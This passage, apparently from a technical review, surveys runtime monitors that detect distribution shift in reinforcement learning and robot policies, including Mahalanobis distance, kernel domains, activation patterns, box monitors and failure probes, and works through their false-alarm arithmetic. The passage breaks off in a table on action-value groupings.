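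*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning. Its Mahalanobis detector fits one such ellipse to all the reference data. Mittag et al. warn that the detector depends on a good covariance estimate and on roughly elliptical data. Data from a policy that does different things in different situations will often not be roughly elliptical.

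### One Gaussian per action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fit several ellipses, one for each action. They proposed their method, MDX, as a monitor for reinforcement learning policies. It measures distance between features, which are the numbers that a hidden layer of the policy network computes from the state. It works as follows:

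1. Run the trained policy without shift, and record the feature vector f(s) and the chosen action for every state.
2. For each action a, compute the mean μₐ and covariance Σₐ of the features recorded with it.
3. For a new state, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every action's Gaussian and keep the smallest: M(s) = minₐ (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ).
4. Raise an alarm if M(s) exceeds the 95 per cent point of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features.

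The 95 per cent point gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per step only if the features recorded with each action are Gaussian, which is doubtful. Many networks replace negative values with zero in their hidden layers, so a feature can be exactly zero for a large share of states, which never happens with a Gaussian. A policy may also take the same action in different situations. Suppose it brakes both at red lights and behind slow cars, and a feature is close to −1 in one case and +1 in the other. The fitted mean is 0, so a novel state with the value 0 has a distance of zero and looks more familiar than any state in the data.

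If the features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the monitor raises more false alarms than intended, especially when the limit is set for a low false-alarm rate. For a single feature that follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, a limit meant to give 5 per cent false alarms gives 6.3 per cent, and one meant to give 0.1 per cent gives almost 1 per cent. The builder can check for this by computing M(s) for ordinary states that were not used for fitting and counting how many exceed the limit.

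The chi-squared limit also assumes the true mean and covariance are known, and estimates of them can be poor for actions the policy rarely takes. With 50 features, the limit is a squared distance of 67.5, set so that 5 per cent of ordinary states exceed it. If the builder fits one action's Gaussian to only 200 independent states, new ordinary states will have an average squared distance of 67.6, and about 46 per cent of them will exceed the limit even if the features are exactly Gaussian. With 10,000 states, close to 5 per cent will exceed it.

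Taking the minimum over actions changes the distribution again, so the chi-squared limit is no longer exact. Suppose one feature is Gaussian with variance 1 for both actions, and its mean is 0 for "left" and 2 for "right". The limit for one feature is 3.84, so a value raises no alarm if it is within 1.96 of either mean. A "left" state with a value of 2.5 is too far from its own mean but close enough to the mean for "right". Almost all the remaining false alarms for "left" states come from values below -1.96, and the false alarm rate falls from 5 to about 2.5 per cent.

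If the Gaussians are correct, using the minimum distance can only reduce false alarms, because it is never larger than the distance to the state's own action. But the monitor also misses more novel inputs, because its familiar region is the union of all the ellipses, which grows with every action whose features occupy a new place. When the clusters are far apart, the minimum is almost always the distance to the right cluster, so the chi-squared limit is nearly exact.

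An earlier version of the paper, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports that the method was effective in experiments on Atari games. The method is meant to detect random outliers, adversarial outliers (inputs deliberately altered to mislead the policy) and out-of-distribution outliers. A monitor can have high accuracy in such a test and still have a high false alarm rate. If half of the test states are ordinary and the monitor catches every outlier, an accuracy of 96 per cent means that it raises false alarms on 8 per cent of the ordinary states. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, its accuracy would be 97.5 per cent.

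The 2024 version added classical control tasks and autonomous driving. Zhang and colleagues also offer two variants that address some of the problems above. Robust Mahalanobis distance estimates the mean and covariance so that a few outliers in the reference data have little effect on them. The second variant sets its threshold from held-out data instead of the chi-squared distribution. This corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't change the shape of the ellipses, so the braking policy's monitor would still accept the empty space between red lights and slow cars.

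### A kernel around every recorded state

Placing a small Gaussian kernel on every reference state avoids assuming any overall shape for the data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to construct an operational design domain, which is normally specified in writing. The method is meant for systems whose designers cannot write down all the operating conditions, especially where the limits of one variable depend on another.

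It starts by merging records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve, so that a system that waits in one place for an hour doesn't give that place extra weight. Each remaining state xᵢ becomes an anchor with an affinity αᵢ(x), a Gaussian kernel whose width can differ between variables and between anchors. The method combines the affinities into a single score between 0 and 1:

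α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

Two anchors, each with an affinity of 0.5, give a score of 0.75, and ten anchors, each with an affinity of 0.2, give 0.89. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the builder can set from held-out data.

The method bases kernel widths on the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. In densely covered places, the width is √(ln N) times this distance, where N is the number of anchors. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels, so a stray record makes only a small area count as familiar. If the builder also has examples of unacceptable states, the method repeatedly shrinks the kernel that contributes most to the score at such a state until the score there is low enough.

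Christensen and colleagues tested the method on VCAS, the vertical part of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 recorded states as anchors. The true domain was known, so they could check the result on a million artificial states. They drew half of these evenly from ranges slightly wider than those permitted and made the other half by adding noise to recorded states. At the most lenient threshold, precision was 1.000 and recall was 0.633.

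The positive class in these figures is "inside the known domain". A precision of 1.000 means practically every state the method accepted was inside. A recall of 0.633 means it accepted 63.3 per cent of the states that were inside. Since 78.9 per cent of the test states were inside, accepting everything would have given a precision of 0.789.

A monitor has to detect when the aircraft leaves the domain, so each rejected state counts as an alarm. About 211,000 of the million test states were outside the domain, and the method rejected nearly all of them. It also rejected about 290,000 states that were inside, so only about 42 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. These false alarms covered about 37 per cent of the states inside the domain, but the rate in ordinary flight should be lower. The wrongly rejected states were mostly in parts of the domain missing from the recorded data,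 and an aircraft that flies as it did in the records would seldom enter them. If its routes or traffic changed, it could enter these parts more often, and the monitor would raise alarms even though the aircraft was still inside the specified domain.

Another experiment compared region shapes. The team marked VCAS states as forbidden if two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach, then built the domain from other states. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of forbidden test states. The kernels accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after the method used known forbidden states to shrink them.

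Christensen and colleagues suggest using the score for graded warnings, so that operators learn of a drift before the system crosses the boundary. This would be difficult in VCAS, where there are so many anchors that the score drops from almost 1 to almost 0 over a short distance. Raising the threshold from 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.9923 lowered recall only from 0.633 to 0.592, so very few states inside the domain had scores between these values. In HCAS, the system's horizontal counterpart, a similar change in threshold lowered recall from 0.655 to 0.461, which suggests a wider transition.

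The paper does not test how well the method works under a shift between development and operation. It also notes that the method finds where data are dense, whether or not operation there is safe, so any dangerous condition in the records becomes part of the domain.

### Windows instead of single states

A vibrating robot arm may pass only through familiar positions and still move in an unfamiliar way. To detect this, the monitor can summarize a short stretch of time as a set of numbers and measure how unusual they are. The detector DEXTER (Nasvytis, Sandbrink, Foerster and others) computes 794 numbers for every state variable. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to two.

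In their abstract, Aljaafari and colleagues describe the two features as the mean of an episode and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. Their algorithm is different. It computes both features for each variable from a window of ten steps, and the kernel compares the last value in the window with the other nine:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

Here s is 1.5 and σ is a tuned constant. The kernel measures how much the variable has moved recently, not how far it is from familiar data. If a joint angle stays at 0.1 for ten steps, the mean is 0.1 and k has its largest value, 1.5. If the angle jumps back and forth between −0.2 and 0.4, the mean is still 0.1, but with σ = 1, k falls to about 0.25.

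DEEDEE then compares the features with familiar data using isolation forests. An isolation forest is a set of trees that cut the feature space at random places, and it gives a point a high anomaly score if a few cuts separate it from the rest. DEEDEE has one forest for each state variable and averages their scores. It cannot detect an unusual combination of variables, because each forest receives only one. Averaging also weakens the signal when only one variable is abnormal. On a robot with 24 variables, that variable's score would have a weight of 1/24 in the average.

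Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE in simulation on Cartpole and two robot arm tasks, Reacher (reaching for a target) and Pusher (pushing an object). They introduced a disturbance partway through each episode and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a step after the disturbance gets a higher score than a step before it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages of their results for DEEDEE, DEXTER and PEDM, a detector by Haider and colleagues that compares each transition with a learned model of the dynamics.

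| Disturbance | Conditions | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-correlated noise in the observations | 12 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Time-correlated noise that alters the transitions | 12 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Changed actions, body mass or forces | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

DEEDEE's abstract claims an average gain of about 5 percentage points in "accuracy", meaning AUROC. DEEDEE leads DEXTER by about that much for noisy observations, but by less than 3 points over all 44 conditions. For severe changes to the actions or forces in Reacher, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72, so a dynamics model can be well worth the extra computation when the dynamics change.

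Training on 45 episodes of Pusher took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER on the same graphics card. DEXTER took about 550 times as long as DEEDEE, close to the 600-fold saving that Aljaafari and colleagues report.

Each feature was also tested alone. In Reacher with changed actions, mass or forces, the kernel scored between 0.50 and 0.55, practically chance, while the mean scored between 0.63 and 0.70. With medium noise in Cartpole's observations, the kernel did better, scoring 0.89 to 0.92 compared with 0.80 for the mean.

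Two details of the experiment may make the results look better than they should. Choosing σ required 100 validation episodes, and a builder who doesn't know what shift to expect may not have suitable ones. Each test also used a policy optimised for that test's noise level, whereas a deployed policy usually hasn't been optimised for the disturbances it encounters.

### Scale, dimension and features

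Kernels depend on the units of the variables, just as Voronoi cells do. Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of fixing kernel widths without regard to the data's scale. On a simple two-dimensional domain, their calibrated regions overlapped the true region with a score of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. With fixed widths, the overlap score was 0.19 to 0.29. The kernel scores still ranked the states almost correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 put the boundary in the wrong place.

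Mahalanobis distance does not depend on units. If an invertible matrix A converts the variables, the mean becomes Aμ and the covariance AΣAᵀ, and the conversion cancels out:

(Ax − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ax − Aμ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

But dividing by the variance makes the monitor extremely sensitive to anything that stayed nearly constant in the reference data. Suppose the temperature in a laboratory had a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees while the builder recorded the data. A temperature one degree above the mean then adds 1/0.0025 = 400 to D², even if temperature has no effect on the robot. Mittag and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance when the covariance matrix is hard to invert. With λ = 0.01, the same deviation adds only 80. However, λ has units, so the distance again depends on the choice of units.

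A change that affects few variables is easier to miss when the data has many variables. For Gaussian data, D² has an average equal to the number of variables, and its random variation also grows with that number. A fixed shift in one variable can become hard to distinguish from this variation, as the table shows for a shift of five standard deviations.

| Independent variables | 95% limit for D² | Chance of an alarm at one step after the shift |
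|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.99 | over 99% |
| 50 | 67.5 | about 69% |
| 512 | 566 | about 19% |

Nearest-neighbour distance also becomes less useful for distinguishing states as the number of variables grows. With 512 independent variables of variance 1, the Euclidean distance between two random states is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 1, so almost all states are about equally far apart. Correlations between variables in real data reduce this problem because the data spread out in fewer directions.

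Kernel density estimation performs noticeably worse even in five dimensions. Christensen and colleagues compared seven methods by how well they ranked test states as inside or outside artificial domains, each with 1,000 anchors. Kernel density estimation came first on a banana-shaped domain in two dimensions but fifth on a five-dimensional domain, where a mixture of a few Gaussians came first and their own method third. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, their method accepted 86 per cent of the states outside the five-dimensional domain. Setting the threshold from held-out data corrected most of this error.

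Choosing what to measure matters as much as choosing the distance formula. MDX measures distance between the policy's features, so it can ignore image changes that are irrelevant to the policy, such as a different background colour. It will also miss a new kind of obstacle if the network never learned to represent it. A monitor could instead compare states by the values the policy assigns to its actions, which would discard even more of the input.

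Mittag and colleagues' detectors can measure the state alone, the state with the action, or the whole transition from one state to the next. A whole transition can reveal changes that no single state does. If a cart's positions at consecutive steps normally have a correlation of 0.9, a sudden jump across the track resembles the displacement (1, −1) in the earlier example, because each position is ordinary but the pair is unusual. The drawback is that a transition has more than twice as many variables as a state.

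Some changes are hard to detect. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a policy for the LunarLander task. Several detected altered observations and sudden switches between operating conditions with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. A delayed observation is an exact copy of an ordinary one, so a distance computed from it alone is just as small.

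## Regions in the activations of the policy network

If the policy network already divides the raw state space into cells, a monitor can use those cells instead of a grid. Many networks do this because they consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron outputs it and counts as on. Otherwise, it outputs zero and counts as off.

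### Linear regions

Suppose a policy receives one number x and has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 3 − x)

Its action is a = 2h₁ − h₂. The neurons switch at x = 1 and x = 3, which gives three regions:

| Input | On-off pattern | Action |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | 01 | x − 3 |
| 1 < x < 3 | 11 | 3x − 5 |
| x ≥ 3 | 10 | 2x − 2 |

The action follows a straight line within each region, so researchers call these linear regions. The pattern 00 never occurs, because no x is both at most 1 and at least 3.

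With more inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a plane. The layer's on-off pattern is a hash code much like SimHash's, except that the planes are learned in training and need not pass through a common point. Neurons in deeper layers switch along surfaces that can bend where they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. The on-off states of all the neurons together identify the region.

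In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted these regions along the paths of reinforcement learning policies to understand what training does to a policy. They did not propose a monitor. They trained networks with 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated tasks in which a jointed body learns to move. They joined the successive states of an episode with straight lines and computed exactly where each line crossed from one region into the next.

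The number of crossings per unit of path was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and deeper networks had slightly more. Along the final policy's path, the number of crossings rose by only about 50 per cent during training. Cohan and colleagues had thought that training might create much smaller regions where the policy spends its time, to allow finer control. Paths produced by random actions crossed regions at about the same density as the trained policy's path. The size of a region is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy ever visits it, so a monitor has to record visits directly.

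Storing every pattern takes little memory, since a pattern of 128 neurons takes 16 bytes and a million different patterns fit in 16 megabytes. The harder problem is that an ordinary run may produce patterns missing from the log. Suppose the line between two successive states crosses ten boundaries. The log contains the patterns at both ends but none from the nine regions in between. A second run along the same path, half a step out of phase, would land in those missing regions and set off an alarm at every step. Doubling the number of neurons would roughly double the number of regions the log skips.

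A policy that seldom repeats its movements would need a longer log than one that often does. Cohan and colleagues found that a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, kept returning to the same regions, which they attribute to its cyclic gait. The builder can check whether the log is long enough with the same episode-by-episode count as for grid cells.

Cohan and colleagues' policies also rescaled their inputs with a rolling average of past observations, which is common in reinforcement learning. This average must stay fixed after training for a monitor to work. If it continued to change, the same state would produce different activation patterns over time, and the average could gradually adjust to the shift the monitor should detect.

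### Accepting similar patterns

A monitor can reduce false alarms by also accepting patterns that nearly match a recorded one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced a method of this kind for image classifiers:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and record the on-off pattern of one layer near the output. Keep a separate record for each class, and include only correctly classified images.
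2. Choose a Hamming distance γ, and accept every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons.
3. In operation, compare each new pattern with the record for the class the network has chosen, and raise a warning if no recorded pattern is close enough.

Suppose a layer has six neurons and the reference data produced three patterns: 110010, 110011 and 001101. The new pattern 110110 differs from the first in one neuron, so the monitor accepts it if γ is at least 1. The pattern 101010 differs from the first in two neurons, and from the others in three and four, so the monitor accepts it only if γ is at least 2. The table shows how quickly the familiar region grows as γ increases.

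| γ | Accepted patterns out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 54 |
| 3 | 64 |

With γ = 3, the monitor can never raise an alarm. Larger layers leave more patterns that can trigger one. With 40 neurons, γ = 2 adds 820 patterns around each recorded one, out of about a trillion possible.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, where they monitored 40 neurons, and on traffic signs, where they monitored 21 neurons for the stop sign only. They report percentages, which match the counts below if the test sets held 10,000 digits and 240 signs.

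| γ | Digits: warnings | Of these, misclassified | Signs: warnings | Of these, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | – | – | 11 | 6 |

For the signs, raising γ removed most of the false alarms, and the monitor still caught almost as many misclassifications, though the numbers are small. For the digits, the monitor caught 82 of the network's 119 misclassifications with γ = 0 but only 19 with γ = 2. None of the images came from a shifted distribution, so the test measured how well warnings indicate errors and did not measure how well they detect novel inputs.

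When moving the method to a policy, the builder has to choose γ from the false alarm rate on held-out episodes without shift, because no one can label each action as correct. The right γ also depends on the size of the network. If crossings increase in proportion to the number of neurons, a network with twice as many neurons will need roughly twice the γ to tolerate the same small movement of the state.

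Hamming distance also ignores how strongly a neuron responds. A change from −0.01 to 0.01 before rectification counts as one difference, but a change from 1 to 1,000 counts as none. In the policy with two neurons, x = 5 and x = 5,000 both give the pattern 10, although the actions are 8 and 9,998. Any ReLU network has a finite number of regions, so the pattern stops changing once a state moves far enough in a straight line.

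Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent large sets of bit strings compactly. A lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but in practice the diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. Olber and colleagues later avoided this limit by keeping the patterns in an ordinary array and using a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them in parallel, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*.

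### Boxes around neuron values

Box monitors use the values of neurons instead of their on-off states. The monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a layer over the reference data, and it raises an alarm when any neuron's value falls outside its range. In the example above, if the reference inputs run from 0 to 5, the first neuron's range is 0 to 4. An input of 5,000 gives it a value of 4,999, which raises an alarm.

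*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) developed such monitors for image classifiers. Each class has its own boxes, built around clusters as in the runway monitor. The method works with any type of neuron, and checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron. On handwritten digits, the monitor checked four layers for 10,000 images in 2 seconds. A monitor that used on-off patterns took 17 seconds for a single layer, and it ran out of memory during construction for a layer of 84 neurons.

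The false alarm rate of a single box has a simple upper bound. Suppose the box comes from N independent reference steps, and a new step also comes from an environment without shift. Each of the N + 1 steps is equally likely to have the highest value of a given neuron, so the new step exceeds the recorded maximum with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). The same applies to the minimum. With d neurons, the false alarm rate per step is therefore at most

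2d / (N + 1)

With 64 neurons and 10,000 independent reference steps, at most about 1.3 per cent of new steps would raise a false alarm. A policy's steps are not independent, but the same argument applies to whole episodes. With 500 reference episodes, at most 128/501, or about 26 per cent, of new episodes would raise a false alarm. If every neuron is a ReLU that output zero at least once in the reference data, no value can fall below its recorded minimum, and the bound drops to about 13 per cent.

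This bound grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, so boxes work in layers where almost all of a grid's cells would be unvisited. The bound does not hold for several boxes, because a vector that falls between them also raises an alarm.

If there are still too many false alarms, the builder can enlarge the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned five of the ten digits, and found that enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent removed all false alarms. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the monitor of Hashemi and colleagues instead raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons leave their ranges. Both changes make the monitor miss more novel inputs.

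### Empty corners

Like the runway monitor's four intervals, a box around neuron values ignores which values occur together. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, ranging from 0 to 1, so the data lie on the diagonal of a unit square. The smallest box around the data is the entire square, including the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though no reference input came near them.

Splitting the data in the middle gives two boxes, one from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). Each has an area of 0.25, so together they accept half the square. In d dimensions, k equal boxes along the diagonal have sides of length 1/k and a total volume of

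k · (1/k)ᵈ = k^(1−d)

This volume overstates how effective clustering is in large layers. If d is even, the point in a box that is farthest from the diagonal has half its coordinates at the minimum and half at the maximum. Its distance from the diagonal is √d/(2k), so using two boxes instead of one only halves that distance.

| Neurons | Share of the volume left by two boxes | Farthest accepted point, one box | Farthest accepted point, two boxes |
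|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3.16 | 1.58 |

With 40 neurons and two boxes, the monitor still accepts some points that are farther from the data than any point in the original square. However many boxes the monitor uses, each box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and data on the diagonal touch only two of them.

The builder therefore needs to know how much empty space remains after clustering. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, estimate this by dividing the original box into a grid and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, five points produce a 5-by-5 grid, and boxes around two clusters touch 4 and 3 cells. The coverage, or share of cells touched, is 7/25, so clustering removed 72 per cent of the original box. Low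 coverage can also mean the boxes are too tight. If every reference vector had its own box, coverage would be very low and almost every new input would raise an alarm.

Wu and colleagues also build boxes from wrong decisions. Their monitor accepts a vector that falls only in boxes from correct decisions and marks a vector as uncertain if it falls in boxes of both kinds. For a policy, the two kinds of boxes could be built from successful and failed episodes, but they would probably overlap a lot because a failed episode usually contains many ordinary steps.

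Another approach is to look directly for corners that contain no training vectors, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) call unsupported in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. They use binary decision diagrams to find these corners without listing all 2ᵈ, and keep those farthest from the data. For a digit classifier, they took ten points from each of 1,000 such corners and passed them through the remaining layers. The network classified many of these points with high confidence.

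Cheng and colleagues then retrained the network to give all ten digits equal probability in these corners. They changed only the layers after the monitored one, so the boxes stayed valid. Accuracy on the test images hardly changed, from 98.8 to 98.84 per cent. This would be a poor remedy for most policies, because giving all actions equal probability would make a policy act at random. Raising an alarm in each unsupported corner would be safer.

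Real inputs can reach these corners. By making small changes to an image of a 1, Cheng and colleagues moved its activations into an unsupported corner and made the network classify it as a 4. They had to search for this image, so the result doesn't show how often a shift in operation would move activations into such a corner.

Octagons, which also limit the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, would fit the diagonal exactly, but the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. Henzinger and colleagues' octagons took 121 seconds, while boxes took 2. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in one layer and raised fewer false alarms. This comparison does not show which shape is better in the same layer.

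Finer activation patterns offer a compromise. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) replaces on and off with four intervals per neuron. If the cuts are at the minimum, midpoint and maximum of the reference data, the diagonal produces only two patterns, with both neurons in the lower half of their range or both in the upper half. The monitor then rejects the empty corners as well as values beyond the recorded range. But the intervals divide the activations into a grid of 4ᵈ cells, which brings back the problem of unvisited cells.

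Formal verification can show that the corners are harmless for one specific property. The 2023 tutorial describes proofs that no activation vector inside the box can make the later layers produce an unsafe output. At run time, the monitor checks that the activations stay in the box. The proof covers every corner, including unvisited ones. But a single unsafe vector in an empty corner makes the proof fail, even if no real input could produce that vector.

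### Allowing for small perturbations

On a laboratory race track, Cheng found that slight changes in lighting during the day caused many false alarms. Enlarging the monitor's regions with validation data did not solve this. He instead calculates which activations a small perturbation of each training input could cause, and sets the monitor to accept all of them in advance.

The builder chooses a maximum perturbation Δ and applies it either to the input or to the output of an early layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y − 0.1. With x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, the result is 0.1, so the neuron is on. If x and y can each change by up to 0.05, the result can change by up to 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it lies between −0.05 and 0.25. The neuron could be on or off, so the monitor records "either". A box monitor would extend the neuron's range to include this interval. For deeper layers, the method passes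 such intervals from one layer to the next.

This guarantees that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input that differs from some training input by at most Δ in every value. The method is also more selective than Hamming distance about which neurons may switch. Hamming distance with γ = 1 lets any one neuron switch, even one that was far from its threshold, while this method lets several switch together, but only those that the perturbation might switch.

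The monitor has no corresponding guarantee of detecting novel inputs. Intervals usually become wider than necessary as they pass through the layers, because the calculation ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. A pattern that allows 30 of 40 neurons to be either on or off accepts about a billion on/off combinations.

The test used a neural network that computed waypoints, the points a vehicle should drive through, from camera images. The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 per cent of ordinary inputs, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125 per cent. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng also created three situations missing from the training data: darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. He reports no detection rates for these, but says that the standard monitor raised warnings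 at a substantially higher rate than in ordinary driving and that the robust version detected roughly as many. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but also gave few warnings.

All these tests of patterns and boxes date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers or, in the waypoint test, a perception network. Henzinger and colleagues named neural network controllers as a next step. Two studies from 2026 use the activations of policies that control robots, but to predict failure rather than to check whether the activations fall in familiar regions.

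### Predicting failure from a robot policy's activations

Both studies use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated manipulation tasks. They ran 100 episodes with unchanged images and 100 with a black rectangle covering part of each image. The success rate fell from 57 to 17 per cent.

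A logistic probe took the activations recorded at every step inside one of the model's 32 blocks, added them up with learned weights, and turned the sum into a probability. It was trained to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from other steps. In the test, only the last 15 steps counted as positive, and the AUROC measured how well the probe ranked these above other steps in failed episodes.

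| Signal | Images in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, block 16 | Black rectangle | 0.972 |
| Logistic probe, block 8 | Black rectangle | 0.952 |
| Logistic probe, block 10 | Black rectangle | 0.801 |
| Variation in the model's actions under small image changes | Black rectangle | 0.496 |
| Logistic probe, block 16, not refitted | Camera jitter | 0.689 |

The highest figure probably overstates how well the probe would work in use. The episodes used for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe was never tested on new situations. The steps before a failure also come late in the episode, so the probe may partly measure how far the episode has progressed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this possibility and describe the result as separating steps in hindsight, not as prediction.

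The probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on episodes with unchanged images, with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from those same episodes. Some of these may have been justified as failure warnings, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 unchanged episodes in the main test, but all of them would be false alarms for a monitor meant to detect distribution shift.

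The probe needs recorded failures for training, whereas a region-based monitor can be built from successful runs alone. The probe's threshold also divides the activation space with a single plane, so the side without alarms is unbounded. Suppose the score is h₁ − h₂, the alarm limit is 3, and both activations lie between 0 and 1 in the reference data. The vector (50, 50) then has a score of 0 and raises no alarm, although it is far outside any box fitted to the data.

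A third kind of image change, altered colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes. A monitor meant to detect failures should therefore have raised no alarms, while one meant to detect shift should have raised an alarm in every episode.

The second study, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to activation patterns. It first converts the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large set of features, only a few of which are on at a time. Its method, MIND, gives a feature a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", if that description is true nearly every time the feature is on. The name must also be accurate on episodes that were not used to choose it.

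For each named feature, MIND tracks whether it is on, what fraction of the time it has been on in each of three windows of different lengths, and how often it has switched. A logistic model, fitted on successful and failed episodes, combines these numbers into a score. MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. The windows allow MIND to detect a policy that keeps switching between familiar patterns, which a monitor that checks one pattern at a time would miss.

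Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on three models in simulation and on one of them, π0.5, with a physical robot. On π0.5, the named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations. That difference is negligible, but the named features also produced half as many false alarms and allow each alarm to be explained. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, for example, MIND can show that the feature for closing was on while the feature for being near the bowl was off.

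To check that the features influence behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues fixed one feature of OpenVLA at a time at a high value while it controlled the robot. For 12 of 14 movements, the arm moved as the feature's name describes in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

MIND's alarm still depends on learned weights, not on whether a combination of features has occurred before, so a new combination raises no alarm if its weighted sum resembles that of a successful episode. A region-based monitor could use the same on-off features as its code. It would record the combinations in successful episodes and accept any other combination within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one. It would need no failed episodes to set its alarm, and could show which features differ from the nearest recorded combination.

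## Grouping states by what the policy decides

A monitor can group states by the policy's decisions, treating two states as alike if the policy would take the same action in both or rate the available actions the same way. Grids, distances and activation patterns instead compare states by what the policy receives or computes before it decides. MDX, which uses one Gaussian per action, also groups states by chosen action, but it then measures distances between features within each group.

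### Chosen actions and action values

Researchers who shrink reinforcement learning tasks by merging states have names for several such groupings. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out three. The coarsest, π*-irrelevance, merges two states if the optimal policy takes the same action in both. Q*-irrelevance is stricter, because every action must have the same value in both states:

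Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

Here Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. The third, model-irrelevance, requires every action to earn the same reward in both states and to lead to each group with the same probability. Checking this takes a model of the environment, which many builders don't have.

A neural network almost never gives exactly the same values for two different states, so the definition needs a tolerance. Merging states whose values differ by less than some ε does not produce clean groups. With ε = 1, a value of 0 matches 0.8, and 0.8 matches 1.6, but 0 does not match 1.6. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoid this by dividing each value by a width d and rounding up:

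⌈Q*(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a

The result is a grid with one axis per action instead of one per state variable. If the values span a range R and there are k actions, the grid can have up to about (R/d)ᵏ groups. Like any grid, it separates some states with nearly the same values. With d = 1, values of 0.01 and 0.99 share an interval, but 0.99 and 1.01 do not.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of one-metre cells, with charging stations at cells 0, 10 and 20. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at a charger. The value of an action is minus the number of steps to a charger, including the action itself. In cell 3, "left" has value −3, and "right" has value −5 because the robot would have to turn back from cell 4.

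| Cell | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Group with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −5 | (−1, −2) |
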